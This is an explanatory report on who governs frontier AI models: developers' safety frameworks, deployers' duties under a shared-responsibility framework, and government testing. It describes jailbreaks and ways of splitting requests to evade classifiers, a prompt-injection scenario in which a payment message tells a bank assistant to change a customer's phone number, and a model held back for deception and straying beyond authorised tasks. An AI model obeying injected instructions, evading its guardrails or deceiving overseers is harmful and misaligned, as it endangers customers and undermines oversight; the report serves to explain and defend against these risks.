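# Who keeps AI models under guardrails: the roles of governments, developers and deployers

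## The actors, the models and the kinds of guardrail

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. The skills that make these models useful often make them dangerous too. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software to help the hospital repair them can also find those flaws for an extortionist. Companies therefore fit their models with guardrails, which are any measures that limit what a model does or who may use it (many sources write "safeguard" or "mitigation"). Building guardrails, checking that they work and deciding whether a model may be released to the public are separate jobs. Several kinds of company and a handful of government bodies share these jobs, mostly by voluntary agreement.

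### Who does what

The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer, a company or public body, uses the model in a product or in its own work. Often, a cloud host runs the model on its own computers and sells the deployer access to it.

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives an example in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a customer-service chatbot reads, and the chatbot gives away personal data from a connected database. The framework holds the model's developer responsible for the model's vulnerability to such attacks and for documenting it, and the cloud host responsible for isolating customers' processes from one another. Whoever built the chatbot is responsible for the input checks and access controls that should have kept it away from the data. The organisation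 that offers the chatbot to customers is responsible for classifying the data and planning for incidents. The chatbot's builder and this organisation are often the same company, the deployer. The boundary between deployer and developer can also shift, because CoSAI counts anyone who substantially modifies a model for distribution as a model provider.

A trusted partner is an organisation that gets early or less restricted access to a model, usually to defend computer systems. The leading case is Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, and said it did not plan to release the model generally. Eleven launch partners got access, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. An outside assessor is a body, other than a developer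 or government, that checks a model or a developer's safety practices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that do similar testing.

One company can hold most of these roles. Google trains Gemini and builds it into its own products. It was also a Glasswing launch partner, and other participants could access Mythos Preview through its cloud. So Google competes with Anthropic, earns money from hosting Anthropic's model and uses that model to defend its own software. Amazon was in much the same position, as a partner that also hosted the model. Its cloud arm admitted only organisations on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Microsoft was also a host and partner, and in May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a collaboration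 with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

### The layers of guardrail

Developers use several guardrails together because each has known ways of failing. The earliest is the choice of training data. A developer can leave out material on weapons or attack methods so that the model never learns it. But vaccine research and pathogen design draw on much of the same biology, and a model can assemble a dangerous answer from harmless pieces, as the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' own association, points out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence which suggests that filtering can keep a model from learning a complex field of science, but works less well against simple tendencies such as toxic language.

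The developer next trains the model to refuse certain requests, either by showing it examples of requests to decline or by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer (or that another AI system prefers, applying written principles). This changes the model's behavior without removing what it has learned. Further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Users can also get past it with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that evades its guardrails, for instance by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

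Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They can also send a blocked request to another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model itself to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests; they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Attackers usually try to get around classifiers by spreading a request over several innocent-looking questions or several accounts.

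Access limits determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everybody and, alongside it, Claude Mythos 5 to a small, vetted group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both products have the same underlying model and differ only in their outer layers, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has sorted security professionals into three tiers, with fewer blocks for those who qualify.

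Monitoring catches what the earlier layers let through. Developers and hosts keep logs, look for patterns across many conversations, close accounts and in severe cases call the police. On Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, authorised Microsoft employees review content that automated systems have flagged but cannot resolve, so the host monitors a model that another company trained. Monitoring reduces users' privacy to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that people working with classified material, who are among the most trusted users, might need strict access controls without detailed monitoring.

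The last guardrails are the deployer's own rules about which databases the model can reach, which actions need a human's approval, and what staff may type into it. Deployers set these rules because they know things the developer can't, such as which of a hospital's records are sensitive.

Control over these layers depends heavily on whether the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found open-weight models particularly hard to protect, because users can easily remove refusals and switch off monitors, and the developer can no longer patch weaknesses.

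| Layer | Who can change it | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Most of the effect, though further training or added documents can supply the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | The developer; a customer with permission to train the model further can weaken it | Little against a determined user |
| Classifiers | The developer or host; a deployer can add its own | Only those that the new operator chooses to run |
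| Limits on access | The developer and host, at times under government pressure | Nothing |
| Monitoring of use | The developer or host; the deployer for its own users | Only what the new operator does |
| Deployer's own rules | The deployer | Everything, if the deployer keeps them |

Safety engineers in older industries prefer to make the product itself harmless, then add protective devices, and rely on instructions last. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on an international safety standard, explain that features built into a product tend to keep working, while devices can fail and people ignore instructions. AI developers cannot yet follow that order with much confidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they rely more on measures applied after deployment than on removing dangerous capabilities, because they can implement and assess the later measures more reliably. Much of the protection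 therefore lasts only as long as a careful company is running the model.

### Testing a model and deciding on its release

A capability test measures what a model can do, often with its guardrails reduced or removed. For example, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

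A guardrail test measures how hard it is to get past a model's guardrails. The testers act as attackers and usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole range of forbidden requests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two models released six months apart, and needed 10 minutes of expert time to extract answers about biological misuse from the earlier one and more than 7 hours from the later one. That is a large improvement, but AISI had by then got past the guardrails of every system it had tested. Before the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and other organisations had spent thousands of hours on such attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, as Quartz (2026) reported. This result is encouraging, but it shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had.

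The two tests measure different things, and a good score on one is a poor guide to the other. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models' general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The effort the company had put into its defences mattered more. AISI therefore ran both tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model ranked among the strongest it had tested at hacking, and AISI's red-teamers, experts who attack a system in order to test it, found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

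Neither test settles whether the model should be released. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a judgement about the public's exposure as much as a technical finding. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than each manufacturer, as Ziosi and colleagues note. For frontier models, the developer usually sets the thresholds in its own safety framework (a published policy that specifies which capabilities require which guardrails), runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. The decision to use a model internally matters too. Companies often use their newest models this way first, and Ziosi and colleagues found that outsiders know far less about how they make that decision.

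### From Bletchley to Mythos

The present arrangement dates from 2023. That July, leading companies made voluntary commitments, including to test their models, report on them and protect them from theft. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) built on those commitments ahead of the international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and stated that it mandated nothing. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

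President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. President Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave US government testers access to major new models before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every frontier company or require test results to be public.

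Anthropic's Mythos Preview renewed attention to government oversight. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic discussed the model's hacking abilities with US officials, AISI got early access, and governments concluded that they needed to verify the company's claims independently. A US draft order would have required a 90-day review before release. The Next Web reported that President Trump rejected it on 21 May 2026 because he feared it would weaken America's lead. On 2 June he signed the voluntary Executive Order 14409 instead. Later that month, his administration nonetheless required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5.

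### Four things that rarely sit with one actor

Hardly any actor has all four things that would help it decide well about a frontier model: knowledge of the model, an incentive to be careful, legal authority and technical staff.

Developers have the knowledge and the staff, but their incentives are mixed. They know what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for good reasons such as security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of the harms fall on third parties, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Developers also have reputations to protect, and Anthropic chose to hold Mythos Preview back from general release, but a competitor with a similar model could have released it.

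Governments, unlike companies, can make law, but they may not use that power. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for a licensing or preclearance requirement. Governments also feel competitive pressure when they fear that a rival country will move faster. Some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity, and major legislation takes years while models improve from month to month.

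AISI shows that a state can hire people able to break the best guardrails, but it still depends on what the developer gives it. Digital Watch reported that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's guardrails after AISI's red-teamers got past them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying that the final version worked.

Deployers know their users and their data better than anyone, and a failure in their own product hurts them directly, but they cannot inspect how the model was made and must rely on the developer's documentation. Harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, since the developer, application builder, deployer and user each contributed to it. CoSAI proposes making exactly one party accountable for each component. That rule is sensible between companies that have contracts with one another, but it is less help to a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using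 somebody else's jailbroken model, because the hospital may have no contract with any of those companies.

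## What developers are responsible for

Developers mostly write their own obligations, in their safety frameworks. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they still choose the thresholds and tests.

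### The steps of a safety framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such a harm and can be measured. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. Persuasion was on an earlier list, but OpenAI now deals with it through its usage rules.

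A developer's list of risks depends on how it defines harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and it restores harmful manipulation to the list.

The next step is to set capability thresholds. OpenAI has two for each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate guardrails before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. For a Critical model, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what guardrails would be adequate.

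Thresholds are hard to write, even for the company that will apply them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one for automating AI research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". The policy's other thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that could sabotage the work people trust them with. None of the thresholds covers hacking, although Fable 5's guardrails are mainly meant to prevent it.

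OpenAI then runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might remove the refusals, and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which can ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group considers all the evidence, not just the test scores. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

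If the model is over a threshold, staff list the ways the harm could occur and choose a guardrail for each, with a measure of how well it has to work. They do this separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm by acting on its own against its developer's intentions. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the guardrails "sufficiently minimize" the remaining risk. Much of the argument about safety frameworks is over who makes that judgement.

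For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope and results of its tests and its reasons for releasing the model. It may leave out details to protect trade secrets or safety. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. At least 200 employees see the uncut report, which makes it harder for management to remove an awkward passage unnoticed.

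The developer keeps looking for failures after release. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and has built an automated system to search for them as well. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares this system with the bounty hunters who attacked the company's biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. By Anthropic's own assessment, the system met its goal of doing at least as well as all of them combined.

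OpenAI had to apply the strictest part of its procedure in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model still in development. The company was already tightening security after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that isolating a model from other systems was not enough to contain it.

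OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and suspended many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false.

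According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first Critical model and released it on 3 September with stronger protections. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI spent time and money on the procedure, but it was defining stricter security requirements during those weeks and then decided for itself that it had done enough. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the update.

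### Who decides, and what would stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already available. This is a sensible safeguard, since a company under commercial pressure will find that argument very attractive.

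Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting both release and development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

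| Company | Who decides | Who can check the decision internally | What should stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a veto when marginal risk is central to the case | For models that could automate AI research, a weak safety case while Anthropic is clearly ahead, or weaker protections than careful rivals have; otherwise the company's own judgement |
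| OpenAI | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | A High or Critical capability without sufficient guardrails |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear to the Future of Life Institute | No body with a clear power to halt a release independently | A Critical Capability Level without adequate mitigations |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot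 commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic argues that AI developers face a collective action problem. It says the danger to society depends on all of them together, so if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research and has clear evidence that nobody else is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs.

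That leaves out the situation that looks most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic left it out deliberately, because it rewrote the policy to deal with that situation. The delay commitments also don't apply to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. For that danger, Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections.

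Anthropic replies that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and adds that it would strongly consider doing so. It clarified this in version 3.1 of the policy after readers raised questions (Anthropic, 2026). The collective action argument is a serious one, since one company's pause would not remove the danger from other companies' models. But every company is free to pause, and the old commitment was valuable because employees, rivals and governments could rely on it in advance and point to it if Anthropic went ahead anyway.

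The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". OpenAI lets itself relax its guardrails if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. To do so, it must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

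Both companies have nonetheless held models back since. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow releases down.

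OpenAI tested its own product, disliked the result and gave up a planned launch, which is strong evidence for self-assessment. But the outcome depended on the company's leadership, who under the 2025 framework could have overruled advice to wait. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. It is also unclear whether the team behind the advice still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

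On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Less than a year earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause.

### The safety margin in Fable 5's classifiers

Developers usually have to decide how strict a model's guardrails should be, and seldom simply whether to release it. Anthropic explained one such decision in unusual detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the US government's order against Claude Fable 5.

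Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to block computer security requests that are plainly harmful, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ones that are ambiguous, such as finding the flaws in a program. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

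The margin catches harmful requests that happen to look innocent, and it also protects against weak jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only the probably harmless requests in the margin and gains nothing dangerous.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. With a wide margin, the classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests but blocks 5% of the harmless ones, while with a narrow margin it catches 90% and blocks 0.5%.

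| Invented figures | Wide margin | Narrow margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 990 | 900 | 90 more |
| Harmful requests that get through | 10 | 100 | 90 fewer |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 49,950 | 4,995 | 44,955 more |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 44,955 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each additional harmful request stopped. It is worthwhile if letting one harmful request through is more than 500 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That seems easy to judge for a request that could help shut down a hospital, but may be harder for one that would produce a clumsy phishing email. The ratio depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 in the million were harmful, the wide margin would block about 5,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped.

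Attackers can also try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one past the narrow margin and about a 10% chance of getting one past the wide margin. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers close accounts, but persistence still makes the wide margin more valuable than it appears from a simple count of requests.

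Anthropic passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a programmer with an innocent question would still get an answer. At the launch, Anthropic told Axios that it expected to send fewer harmless requests to the weaker model as testing continued. At first the opposite happened, because to get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic added a classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The classifier blocks the technique that prompted the government's order in over 99% of cases.

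OpenAI made a similar trade-off with Astra. It acknowledged that limiting the model's hacking abilities would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In both cases the developer chose how strict the limits would be, but its users lose out if they are too strict, and the public suffers most of the harm if they are too loose.

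### The case for self-assessment

The argument for letting developers test their own models and decide whether to release them usually rests on three premises: developers know their models best, whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it, and reputation and law keep developers honest.

Developers have inside knowledge and can test a model throughout its training, but they know less about their models than this suggests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to all of the training and other runs in which models used tools. Outsiders also find things that developers miss. AISI's experts got past the guardrails on GPT-5.5, and researchers at Amazon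 found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that prompted the government's order.

Developers admit to errors. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but Anthropic was assessing its own work, and although it knew the most about the lapses, it also had the most to gain from finding them minor.

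The premise about paying is easier to accept. Developers already put substantial resources into safety. OpenAI has used computing power and lost training time, and Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. However, paying for safety work is different from deciding how much of it is enough. The premise would fit equally well with a system like aviation's, where the government sets the acceptable risk and manufacturers pay to meet it.

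The best-known version of the argument that reputation encourages responsible development is Amodei's "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He grants that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company leading the field speeds everyone else up. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

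The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but rejects the strategy. He thinks a leading company pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as better practices, which is a bad trade-off if even the best current practices are far from adequate. The stock market gave Amodei some support. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November pause, even as criticism from AI safety advocates was growing. One day's trading can't show that caution is profitable, but it counts against the idea that investors always punish it.

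Reputation only works if outsiders can tell careful companies from careless ones, and the *AI Safety Index* is meant to help them do so. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, ranging from dangerous-capability tests to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that even the better frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

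The grades are useful for ranking companies, but they don't measure danger. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the Future of Life Institute published only the averages, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which helps companies that publish a lot. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the index counts Anthropic's weaker pause commitment against the company but gives neither Anthropic nor OpenAI credit for the models they held back in the autumn.

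Even so, the index provides some evidence about which companies reputation influences. Five companies answered the institute's survey, including the top four, but none of the three that got an F did. Companies that rely on a reputation for responsibility to recruit staff and sell products have reason to care about a C+, but others can apparently accept an F, and their models may be just as available to an attacker.

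Law can constrain companies that don't care about their reputation. It has already had some effect on what developers write down. OpenAI wrote the document containing the lower bar of 50 deaths or $1 billion to satisfy California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable and whether the model exceeds it.

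## What deployers are responsible for

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The deployer decides what the system is for. For example, a bank decides that its assistant should answer questions about mortgages, and the developer, cloud host and end user do not make that decision. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while a bank that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model is only a deployer.

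When an AI product goes wrong, customers usually turn to the deployer. In 2024 a Canadian court held Air Canada liable because its chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but the court disagreed (CoSAI, 2026). Air Canada had to pay the passenger $812.02.

### The five layers of the Shared Responsibility Framework

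CoSAI published the framework in May 2026 to stop the developer, the host and the customer from blaming one another after a failure. It divides an AI system into five layers.

The deploying organisation is accountable for the business and usage layer, which covers decisions about why and how it uses AI, including staff training and legal compliance. The information layer covers which data the system may read and who may see the results. It also covers "shadow AI", such as an employee pasting customer records into a chatbot that the employer never approved. Whoever builds the software around the model is responsible for the application layer, which includes input checks, database connections and the mechanism for a human to step in. The host looks after the platform layer, which includes the computers and the tools for checking who is logging in. The developer is accountable for the model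 layer, which covers the training data, the model's built-in safety measures and the documentation of its known weaknesses.

What a customer is responsible for depends on what it buys. For a finished product such as ChatGPT, the vendor writes the system instructions, the standing text that a model reads before each conversation. A customer that builds on a cloud platform writes its own. A customer that rents only the hardware and brings its own model must also supply the guardrails and monitoring.

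CoSAI's framework distinguishes being accountable for a control from being responsible for carrying it out. For content filtering, it makes the developer accountable and the deploying organisation responsible, so the two could still argue about who is at fault if a filter fails. The framework leaves the consequences of failure to contracts and the law. Its contributors include Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco, which all sell AI products or services, and a customer negotiating with such a company may want more than the framework provides.

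### A bank's customer assistant

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. The assistant uses a model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. CoSAI's tables specify who sets most of the controls. Who runs a control largely determines who can see it fail and who can repair it.

| Control | Who sets it | Who can see it fail | Who can repair it |
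|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer | The bank, in its transcripts; the developer if it gets a report or has access to the logs | The developer; the bank can only work around the fault or change models |
| Classifiers | The developer and host; the bank for any it adds | The bank sees harmless questions blocked, but perhaps nobody sees an attack that gets through | Whoever runs the classifier |
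| System instructions | The bank | The bank, in its transcripts | The bank, often within a day |
| Access to accounts | The bank, using the host's login and permission tools | The bank, in its account records | The bank; the host if its tools are at fault |
| Logging | The bank for conversations and account activity; the host for use of its platform | Each for its own logs, sometimes only when an investigator needs a missing record | Each for its own logs |
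| Human approval | The bank | The bank, if it checks what its staff approve | The bank |

Suppose an attacker sends a bank customer one penny, with a message instructing the bank's AI assistant to replace the phone number on the account with the attacker's. The assistant reads the message when the customer asks about the payment. Refusal training may not help, and classifiers that look for hacking or weapons may miss the message, because changing a phone number is an ordinary request. The bank can use system instructions to tell the model to ignore commands in payment messages, but models don't always follow their instructions. But if the bank only lets the assistant read accounts, it can't change the number whatever the model does. If the assistant can change details, a member of staff could call the customer's old number first to confirm the change.

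The bank can do much less to prevent harm if a customer asks the assistant to help write ransomware. Limits on account access don't help, because the harm comes from the answer itself. The bank can add a filter that keeps the assistant to banking, but otherwise it depends on the developer's refusal training and classifiers.

Human approval is the most expensive control in the table. If customers asked for 20,000 account changes a day and each took two minutes to check, the bank would need about 83 people working eight-hour shifts, so it will probably require approval only for the riskiest changes. It must also watch for staff who have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. CoSAI wants organisations to test the override mechanism every quarter for systems that act under human supervision, and the emergency stop every month or after each new deployment for more autonomous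 systems.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has issued guidance on AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the guidance recommends that before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

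### Knowing the context without seeing the model

The main argument for giving deployers this much responsibility is that they know the context best. A bank knows what a normal payment looks like and which customers fraudsters tend to target. The developer serves many kinds of business, and an answer about drug doses that is useful to a hospital nurse may be dangerous on a website for teenagers. If the developer sets one rule for everyone, it will be too strict for some deployers and too loose for others.

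However, deployers cannot inspect the model. CoSAI lists "limited visibility into model behavior and training data" among the risks of buying a finished AI product. A bank that builds on a platform can test the model with its own questions, and CoSAI makes it responsible for doing so, but testing from outside easily misses rare faults. If the model makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 10,000, a bank that runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no mistake. If the bank then has 50,000 real conversations a day, about five of them would contain a serious mistake.

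CoSAI tells deployers to ask the developer for a description of the model's capabilities and weaknesses, documents on its training data, and red-team test results. These help, although the developer writes or commissions most of them, and deployers need staff who can understand them. CoSAI's plan for implementing the framework also includes a committee with an executive sponsor and a separate lead for each of the five layers, which is feasible for a bank but not for a dental practice that uses a chatbot for appointments.

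The argument from context seems right about access to data and approval of actions, where a deployer can limit the damage without understanding the model. It is much weaker for the dangerous knowledge a model may hold and how easily a jailbreak can extract it. A deployer has no special insight into either, so it relies on the developer to have handled both. It also needs the developer to tell it when the model changes, because test results from the old version may not hold for the new one.

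### When a deployer retrains the model

A deployer can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the deployer's own data. At some point this makes the deployer a developer. CoSAI's test is whether the deployer substantially modifies the model for distribution, which gives little guidance to a bank that retrains a model only for its own use. In one of its tables, CoSAI holds the original developer accountable for fine-tuning and makes the application's builder responsible for carrying it out.

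The EU's AI Act calls a developer a "provider". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The guidelines measure computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

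If the company doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original model, its threshold is a third of a fixed figure. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the figure is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For other general-purpose models, the figure is 10²³ FLOP and the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. A company that uses more computing power than the threshold to modify a model takes on a developer's legal duties for that modification.

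Few banks will come near this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The threshold for a systemic-risk model is more than 50,000 times higher.

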